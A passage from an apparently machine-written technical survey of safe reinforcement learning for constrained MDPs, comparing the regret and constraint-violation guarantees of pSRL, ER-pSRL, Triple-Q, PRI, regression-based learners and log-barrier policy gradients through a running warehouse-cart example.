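&\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\big[\hat\kappa_k(s,a)+3\hat\epsilon_k(s,a)\big]\le p .
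\end{aligned}
$$

4. It runs the resulting policy, or the baseline if the program has no solution.

Here $p_s$ is the baseline's risk and $\hat\kappa_k$ is the estimated one-step risk. The program isn't linear because it multiplies two unknowns, $q$ and $\tilde P$. pSRL makes it linear with the same substitution as DOPE, and the resulting program needs 30 variables for the five-state example.

The surcharge of $3\hat\epsilon_k$ is just large enough. Suppose all estimates are within their radii. The predicted risk $\tilde F$ then differs from the true risk by

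$$\tilde F^{\pi}-F^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde P}\sum_{t<\tau}\Big[\hat\kappa_k+3\hat\epsilon_k-\kappa+\sum_{s'\ \text{ordinary}}(\tilde P-P)(s'|s_t,a_t)\,F^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

The estimated one-step risk is too low by at most $\hat\epsilon_k$, so the first part is at least $2\hat\epsilon_k$. The chosen kernel and the true one are each within one radius of the estimate, so they differ by at most two radii per transition. Since $F^{\pi}$ is at most 1, the last part is at least $-2\hat\epsilon_k$. The sum is never negative, so a policy that passes the test is safe.

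DOPE's penalty has a factor of $H$, the episode length, where pSRL's has a factor of 3. pSRL can use a constant because a wrong prediction can change the probability of a bad ending by at most 1, however long the episode is. For episodes of 100 steps, pSRL's penalty is about 33 times smaller.

Mazumdar and colleagues state that every policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 98% for $\delta=0.01$. The theorem has a gap if the process can continue after a violation, because the method then combines two occupancy tables incorrectly when it recovers the policy.

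Because pSRL can return to the baseline at any time, it avoids the gap that Yu and colleagues found in the analysis of DOPE.

The 2024 version of the algorithm had a much smaller exploration bonus, equal to $\hat\epsilon_k$ itself. The paper argues that the policy converges to the best one because the radii shrink to zero. But a radius shrinks only if the learner keeps trying the action, and pessimism about risk can stop it from doing so, as it did with the warehouse's middle aisle. The larger bonus in the 2026 version prevents this and makes a regret bound possible. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, the regret of pSRL is of order

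$$\frac{S\sqrt{A\,T_{\max}^3K}}{p-p_s}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $H=T_{\max}$, this is smaller than DOPE's bound by a factor of $T_{\max}^{1.5}$. The smaller surcharge accounts for a factor of $T_{\max}$ and the pooled counts for the remaining $\sqrt{T_{\max}}$.

The proof assumes that the program has a solution, so it does not count the episodes that run the baseline. The argument that bounds the baseline phase of OptPess-LP also bounds these episodes. The program has a solution once the baseline's radii sum to at most a quarter of the safety margin, so there are at most $S^2AT_{\max}/(p-p_s)^2$ baseline episodes, again up to constants and logarithmic factors.

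### What the proxy states are for

The 2024 paper defines a proxy set as a set of ordinary states that the agent always enters before it can enter a forbidden one. The baseline has to be careful only in these states, which are states 2 and 3 in the five-state example.

The 2026 paper adds a second condition, that the agent moves from a proxy state to a forbidden one with probability 1. Its formula requires the risks of all actions in the state to sum to 1. In states 2 and 3, which the paper names as the proxy states, the sum is 0.8, so neither would qualify. Read literally, the condition would also rule out safe actions, which the baseline needs in these states. The 2024 definition is therefore preferable.

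From a state outside the proxy set, the agent can reach a forbidden state only through a proxy state, so the state's risk is at most that of the riskiest proxy state. The 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that an ordinary state outside the proxy set is no riskier than even the least risky proxy state. The baseline in the five-state example contradicts this, because its risk is 0.0872 from state 1, which is outside the proxy set, and 0.08 from state 3, which is in it.

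Neither algorithm uses the proxy set outside the baseline, although both could. The one-step risk is zero in every state outside the proxy set, so a learner given that set doesn't need to estimate the risk there. One of the three $\hat\epsilon_k$ in the surcharge covers the error in that estimate, so a surcharge of $2\hat\epsilon_k$ would be enough outside the proxy set.

### Why pSRL's policies jump

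pSRL's policy comes from a corner of the linear program's feasible region. When two corners are almost equally good, a small change in the estimates can move the solution from one to the other, and the policy changes abruptly.

The exploration bonus makes such jumps common. With the published settings of $p=0.5$, $p_s=0.116$ and $T_{\max}=5$, the bonus is $20/0.384\approx52$ times $\hat\epsilon_k$. The rewards in the example are between 0.1 and 0.4, so at first the bonuses are far larger. The program favours the actions with the widest radii until new visits narrow those radii, then switches to other actions. With the formulas as printed, the bonus for the risky action in state 3 takes more than ten million visits to fall below 0.1.

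ER-pSRL, which stands for "entropy-regularized $p$-safe reinforcement learning", replaces this bonus with one based on entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The new objective is

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[q(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\,\hat\epsilon_k(s,a)\,\mathcal H\big(q(s,a)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal H(q)=-\frac{q}{2T_{\max}}\ln\frac{q+\eta}{2T_{\max}},$$

with a small constant $\eta$ and

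$$\alpha=\frac{8T_{\max}^2}{(p-p_s)\,\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{T_{\max}+\eta}} .$$

ER-pSRL keeps the constraints and the rule for using the baseline from pSRL, so any policy it can choose has passed pSRL's safety test.

The entropy bonus in ER-pSRL has diminishing returns, whereas the bonus in pSRL doubles when the policy takes an action twice as often. With $T_{\max}=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, an action that the ER-pSRL policy hardly ever takes earns about twice as much bonus per use as one that it takes once per episode. The best solution is therefore usually a mixture.

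Suppose the agent must choose between two actions it has tried equally often, with estimated rewards that differ by 0.01. A policy computed by linear programming always takes the action with the higher estimate. If new data reverse the difference, its probability of taking that action drops from 100% to 0%. With the entropy bonus at its published strength and $\hat\epsilon_k=0.001$ for both actions, the probability falls only from about 53% to 47%.

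The entropy bonus makes the objective strictly concave in $q$, so the best occupancy measure is unique and changes continuously with the estimates. The bonus is proportional to $\hat\epsilon_k$, so the program approaches the ordinary linear program as the radii shrink. The solution can then change sharply again, but by that time the estimates are accurate, and switching between two policies that look equally good does little harm.

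ER-pSRL has to solve a convex program before each episode instead of a linear one. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest speeding this up by adapting the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves similar problems efficiently in optimal transport.

### The simulations

Mazumdar and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the five-state example, with $p=0.5$, $\delta=0.01$, $T_{\max}=5$ and $\eta=0.1$. The curves are averages over five runs.

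- **Regret per episode.** pSRL's regret fluctuated strongly from one episode to the next, while ER-pSRL's stayed relatively stable.
- **Total regret.** ER-pSRL's total regret was lower than pSRL's throughout.
- **Safety.** For both algorithms, the risk minus that of the best safe policy stayed below zero. The best safe policy's risk is exactly 0.5, so the average risk was always within the limit. An average over five runs could still hide a violation in one of them.
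- **Proxy states.** ER-pSRL had lower total regret when it knew the proxy states. When it didn't, its baseline took action 2 in state 1 as well 90% of the time.

The two baselines in the last comparison earn almost the same per episode, 0.2317 and 0.2306, so the advantage of knowing the proxy states must come mainly from the data the agent collects. An agent that knows the proxy states tries both actions in state 1 equally often, while an agent without this knowledge tries action 1 only 10% of the time. The best safe policy takes action 1 in 46% of episodes.

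The printed formulas imply a long baseline phase even in this tiny problem. In a planned run of 100,000 episodes, the program first has a solution after about 17,000. A run of fewer than about 15,000 episodes would never leave the baseline, so the two algorithms would behave identically. Since their curves differ, the runs must have been longer or have used smaller radii that the safety theorem wouldn't cover.

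The experiment supports the claim that entropy makes learning smoother, but the test is favourable because the best safe policy takes the two actions in state 1 almost equally often, which entropy also encourages. The comparison doesn't include DOPE or any other safe algorithm, so it can't show whether ER-pSRL improves on them.

### Does entropy remove the cost of a small margin?

The most striking claim about ER-pSRL concerns its regret bound, which Mazumdar and colleagues give as

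$$S\sqrt{A\,T_{\max}^3K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Unlike pSRL's bound, it doesn't contain the safety margin $m=p-p_s$. They conclude that ER-pSRL keeps a stable bound even when the baseline's risk is close to the limit.

The proof doesn't support this. Near its end, the regret includes the sum of all the radii along the agent's trajectories, multiplied by

$$\frac{\alpha}{2T_{\max}}\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{\eta}=\frac{4T_{\max}}{m}\cdot\frac{\ln(2T_{\max}/\eta)}{\ln\big(2T_{\max}/(T_{\max}+\eta)\big)} .$$

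The margin is in the denominator because it is part of $\alpha$, but it is missing from the last line of the proof. With the margin restored, the bound is of the same order as pSRL's. For $T_{\max}=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the last fraction is about 6.8, so this part of the regret bound is nearly seven times the corresponding part of pSRL's.

A different proof might still remove the margin, so we check the claim against the known lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* explains that a regret bound also limits how many episodes it takes to find a good policy. The mixture of all $K$ policies falls short of the best safe policy by exactly $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$. If the regret is at most $C\sqrt K$, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ after $K=C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The table gives the result for a problem the size of the five-state example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$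 and the constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Bound | Episodes | With a margin of 0.4 | With a margin of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pSRL | $S^2AT_{\max}^3/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| ER-pSRL as published | $S^2AT_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| ER-pSRL with the margin restored | $S^2AT_{\max}^3/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ | 16 million | 1.6 billion |

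The lower bound for strict feasibility is of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where the Slater constant $\zeta$ is at least as large as the margin. It doesn't apply directly here, because its setting allows a total safety cost as high as $H$, while here that cost is a probability and can't exceed 1. Its setting also allows transition probabilities to change from step to step, which gives the learner more to find out. These differences explain why even pSRL's bound has a lower power of the episode length, but not why a bound would not depend on the margin.

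The two-action example of Vaswani and colleagues, adapted to $p$-safety, shows that the margin matters here as well. The agent takes one action and ends up at the goal or in a forbidden state. The baseline action earns nothing and has a known risk of $p-m$. The other earns 1 and has a risk of $p+m$, which the learner has to estimate.

If the learner can't rule out that the second action's risk is higher by a small amount $e$, it can take that action with a probability of at most $m/(2m+e)$ instead of one half, which loses about $e/(4m)$ in reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, it must know the risk to within $4m\varepsilon$. For $p=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that takes about 15,000 trials with a margin of 0.1, 1.6 million with 0.01 and 160 million with 0.001. The published bound for ER-pSRL would allow the same number of episodes in all three cases, because none of its constants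 or logarithmic factors depends on the margin. The example meets all the assumptions of the theorem, so the published bound can't be right.

The same example shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm that keeps every episode safe can avoid the factor of $1/m$ in front of $\sqrt K$. In $K$ episodes, the learner can estimate the risk only to within about $1/\sqrt K$, so its regret is at least of order $\sqrt K/m$ once $K$ is well above $1/m^2$. Because the example has only one decision, its limit on the probability of a bad ending is also a limit on expected cost. The factor is therefore unavoidable for both types of limit, which the bounds for expected-cost limits leave open.

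Entropy can't help with the baseline phase either, because both algorithms leave the baseline only when the same constraints have a solution. If even the safest policy has a risk of exactly $p$, the terms added to the predicted risk always push it above the limit, so both algorithms run the baseline forever.

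## Can Q-learning avoid violations without estimating transitions?

Q-learning methods keep a table of values instead of transition probabilities. They can meet a safety limit on average over a long run, but as of late 2026 none of the main ones keeps every episode safe. Triple-Q, the best known, guarantees zero violation only in total across episodes, so very safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

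*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) combined the Q-learning of Jin and colleagues with a weight on safety, and gave bounds on regret and total violation that both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. A year later, Wei and colleagues reduced the total violation to zero with Triple-Q.

### How Triple-Q works

Triple-Q treats the safety limit as a minimum on utility. If the utility of a step is one minus its cost, the warehouse cart's limit of 0.2 bumps per trip becomes a minimum total utility of $\rho=1.8$ over two steps. The short aisle has an expected utility of 1.7, and the long aisle has 1.9.

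The learner keeps a table $Q_r$ of the reward to come, a table $Q_g$ of the utility to come, and a single number $Z$, the "virtual queue". The name comes from the study of networks, where a queue grows when more jobs arrive than leave. Here the required utility arrives and the utility earned leaves, so $Z$ measures how far the learner has fallen behind. Every table entry starts at $H$, the highest possible value, and $Z$ starts at zero. The learner then works as follows:

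1. **Acting.** In each state it takes the action with the highest combined score,
$$Q_{r,h}(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}\,Q_{g,h}(s,a),\qquad \eta=K^{0.2}.$$
The ratio $Z/\eta$ is the weight on safety.
2. **Learning.** Once it has reached the next state $s'$ and chosen its next action $a'$, it updates the entry for the previous action:
$$Q_{r,h}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_{r,h}(s,a)+\alpha_t\big[r_h(s,a)+Q_{r,h+1}(s',a')+\beta_t\big],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{K^{0.2}+1}{K^{0.2}+t}.$$
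Here $t$ counts the visits to this entry since the last reset, and $\beta_t$ is an exploration bonus that shrinks with $t$. It updates $Q_g$ in the same way.
3. **Updating the queue.** After every $K^{0.6}$ episodes, which make up a frame, it sets
$$Z\leftarrow\big[Z+\rho+\varepsilon-\bar G\big]_+,$$
where $\bar G$ is the average utility per episode that its table predicted during the frame. The tightening term $\varepsilon$ makes it aim for more utility than the limit requires.
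4. **Resetting.** It sets the visit counts back to zero and adds an extra bonus to $Q_r$. If either table's entry for an action reaches $H$, both entries go back to $H$.

Each trip down the short aisle moves the cart's utility estimate towards 2 if the floor is clear and towards 1 if the cart hits a shelf. Apart from the bonuses, the estimate settles near 1.7, although the cart never uses transition probabilities or counts how often each outcome happens.

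In step 2, ordinary Q-learning would use the value of the best next action. Triple-Q uses the value of the action the learner actually takes, because the action with the most reward may not have the highest combined score.

The resets are necessary because a new weight on safety can change what the learner does later in the episode, which makes the old values wrong. The first update after a reset has $\alpha_1=1$, so it overwrites the old entry completely. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ten billion episodes, the extra bonus is about 1,160, although no value can exceed 10. Both tables therefore return to their starting values in every frame, and only $Z$ carries over.

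### The queue in numbers

Suppose the cart makes ten billion trips. Then $\eta=100$, and there are 10,000 frames of a million trips each. To isolate the effect of the queue, suppose also that both tables are exact throughout and that $\varepsilon=0.05$. The two aisles' scores tie when the weight is 2, which means $Z=200$, and the cart then takes the short aisle.

A frame in the short aisle adds $1.8+0.05-1.7=0.15$ to the queue. A frame in the long aisle changes it by $1.8+0.05-1.9=-0.05$.

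| Frame | Queue at the start | Weight on safety | Aisle | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Short | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | Short | 0.30 |
| 1,334 | 199.95 | 1.9995 | Short | 200.10 |
| 1,335 | 200.10 | 2.0010 | Long | 200.05 |
| 1,336 | 200.05 | 2.0005 | Long | 200.00 |
| 1,337 | 200.00 | 2.0000 | Short | 200.15 |

The cart exceeds its limit on each of the first 1.3 billion trips. After that it repeats a cycle of one frame in the short aisle and three in the long one. Over the whole run, 3.5 billion trips exceed the limit by 0.1 expected bumps each, and 6.5 billion stay below it by the same amount. The overshoots add up to 350 million expected bumps, but subtracting the amounts below the limit gives −300 million, which counts as no violation under Triple-Q's measure.

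A shorter run would do worse. With 100,000 trips, there are only 100 frames and the weight on safety ends at 1.5, so the cart would take the short aisle every time.

### What the guarantee covers

The measure in the theorem is the expected signed sum of the shortfalls in utility, which equals the sum of the excess costs $e_k$. For large enough $K$, Wei and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}}{\zeta}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K e_k\Big]\le 0,$$

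where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors and $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. The signed sum itself is also at most zero, except with a probability of order $e^{-K^{0.2}}+1/K^2$, again up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need a baseline policy or the value of $\zeta$.

The proof of zero violation comes from adding up the queue updates. Each update adds the frame's average shortfall and $\varepsilon$ to the queue, so

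$$\sum_{k=1}^K e_k\;\le\;K^{0.6}\,Z_{\text{end}}-K\varepsilon+\text{(total overestimate of utility)} .$$

For the cart, this is $200-500+0=-300$ million. In general, the queue stays at order $K^{0.2}/\zeta$, so the first term and the estimation errors are both of order $K^{0.8}$. The tightening $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $K^{-0.2}$, so $K\varepsilon$ is also of order $K^{0.8}$, with a constant large enough to outweigh the other two terms.

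The regret is of order $K^{0.8}$ for related reasons. Aiming for extra utility reduces the reward by up to $H\varepsilon/\zeta$ per episode, and relearning the tables adds about $K^{0.4}$ to the regret in each of $K^{0.4}$ frames. At this rate, halving the average regret takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a bound of order $\sqrt K$.

"Large enough" is a severe condition. It requires

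$$K\ge\Big(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\zeta}\Big)^5\quad\text{and}\quad K\ge e^{1/\zeta},\qquad \iota=128\ln\big(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K\big).$$

With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\zeta=1$, that is about $10^{57}$ episodes. Even with the constants and the logarithm set to 1, it is about $10^{19}$.

Triple-Q did much better in experiments. In a grid world where the agent was allowed to hit obstacles six times on average, it learned a good policy that stayed within this limit after about 20,000 episodes. A version with neural networks learned to steer around hazards in 0.45 million training steps, compared with 4.5 million for a competing method, WCSAC. The grid-world runs must have used smaller constants than the theorem, because the printed $\varepsilon$ would require more utility than an episode can provide.

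### Why the queue reacts too late

The queue records past shortfalls. It starts at zero and changes only when a frame ends, so safety doesn't affect the learner's choices during the first frame. The queue also relies on predicted utilities, which start at their highest possible value. An action that has already caused harm can therefore still be rated as safe until enough visits have lowered its predicted utility.

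Starting with a long queue would not make the first episode safe. A long queue puts more weight on safety, but all entries in both tables equal $H$ at the start, so every action has the same combined score whatever the weight. The learner therefore can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The resets also bring back high estimates, which can lead the learner to try dangerous actions again in later frames.

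### From $K^{4/5}$ to $\sqrt K$

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022) reduced the regret to order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ for linear CMDPs with $d$ features. Its learner keeps all past transitions and recomputes its values from them by regression before every episode. It needs no frames because it can compute new values from old data when the weight on safety changes, whereas Triple-Q has to act in the environment again.

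It also chooses actions with a softmax instead of always taking the best-scoring one. The proof requires the reward and utility estimates to be reliable for every policy the learner might compute. A learner that always takes the best-scoring action switches abruptly between actions, which makes the set of possible value functions too large for the proof. The softmax avoids these abrupt switches.

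Violation here is the sum of signed violations across episodes, set to zero if negative, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. Its bound is of the same order as the regret, and a variant reduces the violation to zero in long runs but earns slightly less reward. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) extends the zero-violation results to environments whose rewards, utilities and transitions drift over time.

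For problems with a table of states, PRI reaches regret of order $H\sqrt K$. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, built it on the fact that some optimal policy needs no more random choices than there are constraints. The name stands for its phases:

- **Pruning.** PRI runs Triple-Q many times for $K^{0.25}$ episodes, with and without a given action, and drops the action if the average reward hardly changes and the constraints still hold. With one constraint, at most two deterministic policies remain.
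- **Refinement.** It runs the remaining policies in turn over $K$ episodes and adjusts their shares, to earn the most reward while just meeting a slightly tightened constraint.
- **Identification.** It runs the final mixture for another $K$ episodes, counts how often it takes each action in each state, and turns these frequencies into one policy.

The guarantee requires a "well-separated" problem, meaning that if removing some actions rules out every optimal policy, then any policy that uses only the remaining actions must either earn less than the optimum or miss a constraint by at least a fixed amount that doesn't depend on $K$. Zhou and colleagues also prove that for any learner there is a well-separated problem in which either the regret or the violation is at least of order $H\sqrt K$. A learner with zero violation therefore can't have regret of a lower order in all such problems.

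PRI's zero violation is again an expected signed sum, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. If pruning left the cart with its two aisles, refinement would send it down the short one in about half of its episodes, and its total overshoot would grow in proportion to $K$. Zhou and colleagues report that a modified version of PRI keeps the violation to order $H\sqrt K$ even when episodes can't offset each other.

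Pruning is also very coarse at practical run lengths. It treats two average rewards as equal if they differ by at most $4/K^{0.03}$. For 100 million episodes, this tolerance is 2.3, while the average rewards of the cart's two aisles differ by 0.4. The tolerance falls to 0.1 only at about $10^{53}$ episodes.

In a synthetic problem with 8 million episodes, PRI had a regret of 68,900, compared with 1.57 million for Triple-Q. In a grid world, their regrets were 169,000 and 3.19 million. The signed violation was negative for both algorithms in both tests, but this doesn't show how many episodes were unsafe.

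### Counting only the overshoots

*Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) removes the cancellation. Its learner adjusts the weight on safety before each episode instead of after it. The learner starts with a weight of zero, computes the resulting policy and its predicted utility, and raises the weight until the predicted utility meets the requirement or the weight reaches $\sqrt K$. Both the regret and the sum of overshoots are of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, and these bounds don't require a strictly safe policy to exist.

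The learner makes this check before acting, but the predicted utility includes a bonus for uncertainty, so a policy passes if it would be safe under favourable assumptions. With one feature for each state-action pair, the bonus in the first episode is so large that every action appears perfectly safe. The learner therefore accepts a weight of zero and picks its actions at random. Ghosh and colleagues openly accept this because an agent with no prior information about the constraint can't know which policies meet it.

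In their experiment of 300,000 episodes, the 2024 algorithm began to select safe policies only after about 150,000. Their 2022 algorithm and Liu and colleagues' OptPess-PrimalDual were still accumulating overshoots at the end.

The search is also slow in theory. The proof requires such small increases in the weight that, with 10 features, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the search could try more than $10^{100}$ values before a single episode. The experiment used much larger increases. Yu and colleagues avoid the search in their 2026 algorithms for adversarial linear CMDPs by updating the weight once per episode with a closed formula. But their learner also begins with random actions, and it returns to them whenever it has enough new data to start a new round of estimates.

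| Algorithm | Regret | Measure of violation | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-Q | $H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}/\zeta$ | Signed sum | 0 for large $K$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2022 | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | Signed sum, clipped at the end | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, or 0 for large $K$ |
| PRI, well-separated problems | $H\sqrt K$ | Signed sum | 0 for large $K$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | Sum of overshoots | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ |
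| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\sqrt{dH^5K}$ | Sum of overshoots | Same as the regret |

*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) introduces APMPO, whose violation bound also doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Its rate is nearly the best possible if a safety margin exists. None of these results guarantees that any particular episode is safe, including the first.

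Some bounds leave out part of the learner's behaviour. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* counts one episode per round, but its learner also gathers two extra transitions for every step $h$. It collects each in a separate run, following its previous policy up to that step and then taking a random action. With 10 steps, the bounds omit 20 runs per round, including the random actions.

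### Memory and computation

Triple-Q's main advantage is that it needs little memory or computation. The table compares it with methods that estimate the kernel and with the regression methods, for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, 10 features and a million episodes.

| Method | What it stores | Numbers stored | Main work per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-Q | Two value tables and visit counts, $3SAH$ | 60,000 | Comparing 10 scores and updating two entries at each step |
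| Linear program over kernels, as in DOPE | Transition counts, $S^2AH$ | 2 million | A program with about 2 million variables |
| Regression on features | $d^2H+dAKH$ | 2 billion | Recomputing values from all past transitions |

The regression methods use an amount of memory that grows with every episode but doesn't depend on the number of states, so they can be used when there are too many states for a table. The total computing time of the algorithm by Yu and colleagues grows with $K^2$, because each episode's estimates draw on all earlier ones.

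For a small table of states, calling regression "model-free" is questionable. With one feature for each state and action, the predicted value of the next state is

$$\sum_{s'}\frac{N_h(s,a,s')}{N_h(s,a)+1}\,\hat V_{h+1}(s'),$$

which is almost exactly what a learner would compute from an estimated kernel. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly give the memory of their 2024 algorithm in this case as $S^2AH$, the same as for a kernel-estimating method.

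Triple-Q also loses its memory advantage if the user wants one good policy at the end. Its guarantee covers only the mixture of all $K$ policies, each defined by two tables and a queue length. Storing a million of them in full would take 40 billion numbers. Wei and colleagues suggest freezing the tables after training and letting only the queue keep changing. This worked well in their grid world but is unproven. PRI's last phase solves the problem in well-separated cases.

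### What a Q-table leaves out

A learner that estimates the transition probabilities can keep every episode safe because it can bound a policy's cost before running it. Q-values, however, describe an action's cost only if the learner follows its earlier policy afterward.

Suppose every trip begins with the same action, which takes the cart to a crossing with probability $x$ and to open floor otherwise. The cart has always driven slowly from there, at an expected cost of 0.1 in either place. A few trials have shown that driving fast at the crossing costs 0.6. The table then holds these values:

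$$Q_c(\text{start})=0.1,\qquad Q_c(\text{crossing},\text{slow})=0.1,\qquad Q_c(\text{crossing},\text{fast})=0.6 .$$

They are the same for every $x$. A policy that drives fast at the crossing has a cost of $0.1+0.5x$, which is 0.15 if $x=0.1$ and 0.55 if $x=0.9$. With a limit of 0.2, the policy is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. The cart can't distinguish the two cases from the table, but it could if it had counted its arrivals at the crossing.

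Triple-Q's tables are even less informative. They mix outcomes from the many policies used in a frame, and the proof shows only that the combined score is an overestimate, not whether either table alone is too high or too low. The utility table therefore doesn't bound the cost of any single policy, even the current one.

Kitamura and colleagues' regression-based algorithm fills this gap. Before running each new policy, the algorithm uses pessimistic cost estimates to test it against the transitions it has stored.

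A learner that stores only Q-values could still use a cruder bound, if it has accurate cost values for a fixed baseline $\pi_0$. The cost of a new policy $\pi$ is at most

$$V_c^{\pi_0}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_h(a|s)\,Q_{c,h}^{\pi_0}(s,a)-V_{c,h}^{\pi_0}(s)\Big],$$

because at each step the change can't add more to the expected cost than it does in the worst state. The formula contains no transition probabilities. For the cart it gives $0.1+0.5y$, where $y$ is the probability of driving fast at the crossing, so $y$ may be at most 0.2. If the cart reaches the crossing on only one trip in ten, it could safely drive fast there every time, so the bound costs it most of the possible gain. None of the Q-learning algorithms above uses such a bound, but log-barrier methods for policy gradients rely on a similar idea, keeping each change to the policy small enough to be safe.

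## Can policy gradients stay safe without estimating transitions?

Policy-gradient methods can keep every policy safe, with high probability, without estimating the transition kernel. They start from a safe policy and change it a little at a time. Before each change, the learner needs to estimate only how far the current policy's cost lies below the limit and how fast the change could raise that cost. It can do this by running the current policy repeatedly, but this can take millions of runs.

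### Estimating a gradient from runs

The parameters of a policy are the numbers $\theta$ that determine its action probabilities, such as the weights of a neural network. The policy gradient is the list of rates at which expected reward changes with each parameter. The expected safety cost has a gradient defined the same way.

A policy's expected cost depends on the kernel, but a learner can estimate the gradient without it. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard derivation. The probability of a whole run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the derivative because they don't depend on $\theta$. This leaves

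$$\nabla V_c^{\theta}=\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[(\text{total cost of the run})\times\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

and the learner can average the quantity in brackets over its runs.

Suppose the warehouse cart takes the short aisle with probability $x=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-x$ for the short aisle and $-x$ for the long one. Averaged over many trips, the formula gives $0.3x(1-x)-0.1x(1-x)=0.2x(1-x)$, which is the true slope of the expected cost. The cart can estimate this slope without knowing the figures 0.3 and 0.1, because the bumps it records already reflect them.

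### A barrier at the safety limit

Following the reward gradient alone would carry the policy over the limit. The log-barrier method adds a term that falls to minus infinity as the gap between the cost and the limit closes:

$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_r^\theta+\eta\,\ln\big(b-V_c^\theta\big).$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla B_\eta(\theta)=\nabla V_r^\theta-\frac{\eta}{b-V_c^\theta}\,\nabla V_c^\theta .$$

The fraction is a weight on safety, like $\lambda$ in the primal-dual methods, but it depends on the current gap rather than past violations. Halving the gap doubles the weight. When the policy is close enough to the limit, the cost term outweighs the reward term and the update makes the policy safer.

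For the cart, it is simplest to use $x$ itself as the parameter. The reward is $0.6+0.4x$ and the gap is $0.1-0.2x$, so the barrier's slope is $0.4-\eta/(0.5-x)$. With $\eta=0.04$, it takes these values:

| Probability of the short aisle | Expected bumps | Gap to the limit | Weight on safety | Slope of the barrier objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 |
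| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 20 | −3.6 |

The slope is zero at $x=0.4$, where the cart earns 0.76. The best safe policy earns 0.8, so the barrier lowers the reward by exactly $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ brings the cart closer to the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best policy lies on the limit whenever the limit binds, while standard gradient methods often settle inside it. Its method steers towards the limit from either side, but its guarantees assume exact gradients and cover only where the policy ends up, not safety during learning.

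### How large a step is safe

The barrier alone doesn't keep the cart safe, because a large step can cross it. From $x=0$, a step of twice the slope takes the cart to $x=0.64$, where the cost is 0.228.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with an algorithm called LB-SGD. They designed it for any task in which the limits are unknown and each trial has to respect them, such as tuning a machine without overheating it. With one constraint, it multiplies the gradient by

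$$\psi=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\hat M},\ \frac{g}{\sqrt{Mg}+2\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\nabla B_\eta\|}\right\},\qquad \hat M=M+\frac{10M\eta}{g}+\frac{8\eta\beta^2}{g^2}.$$

Here $g$ is a lower bound on the gap, $\beta$ is an upper bound on the slope of the cost in the direction of the step, and $M$ limits how fast slopes can change. A step of length $z$ raises the cost by at most $\beta z+Mz^2/2$. The second term in the minimum keeps this bound below $g/2$, so no step uses more than half of the gap. The first term keeps the step short enough for the barrier objective to increase.

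For the cart, $M=0$ because reward and cost are linear in $x$. With exact values, it moves from $x=0$ to 0.25, then 0.297, then 0.323, and its cost rises from 0.1 to 0.15, then 0.159, then 0.165. The steps shrink as it approaches $x=0.4$.

Safe Bayesian optimisation, an older approach, fits a statistical model of the constraint over the whole parameter space. Usmanova and colleagues object that the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes it hard to use for large policies.

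### LB-SGD in a constrained MDP

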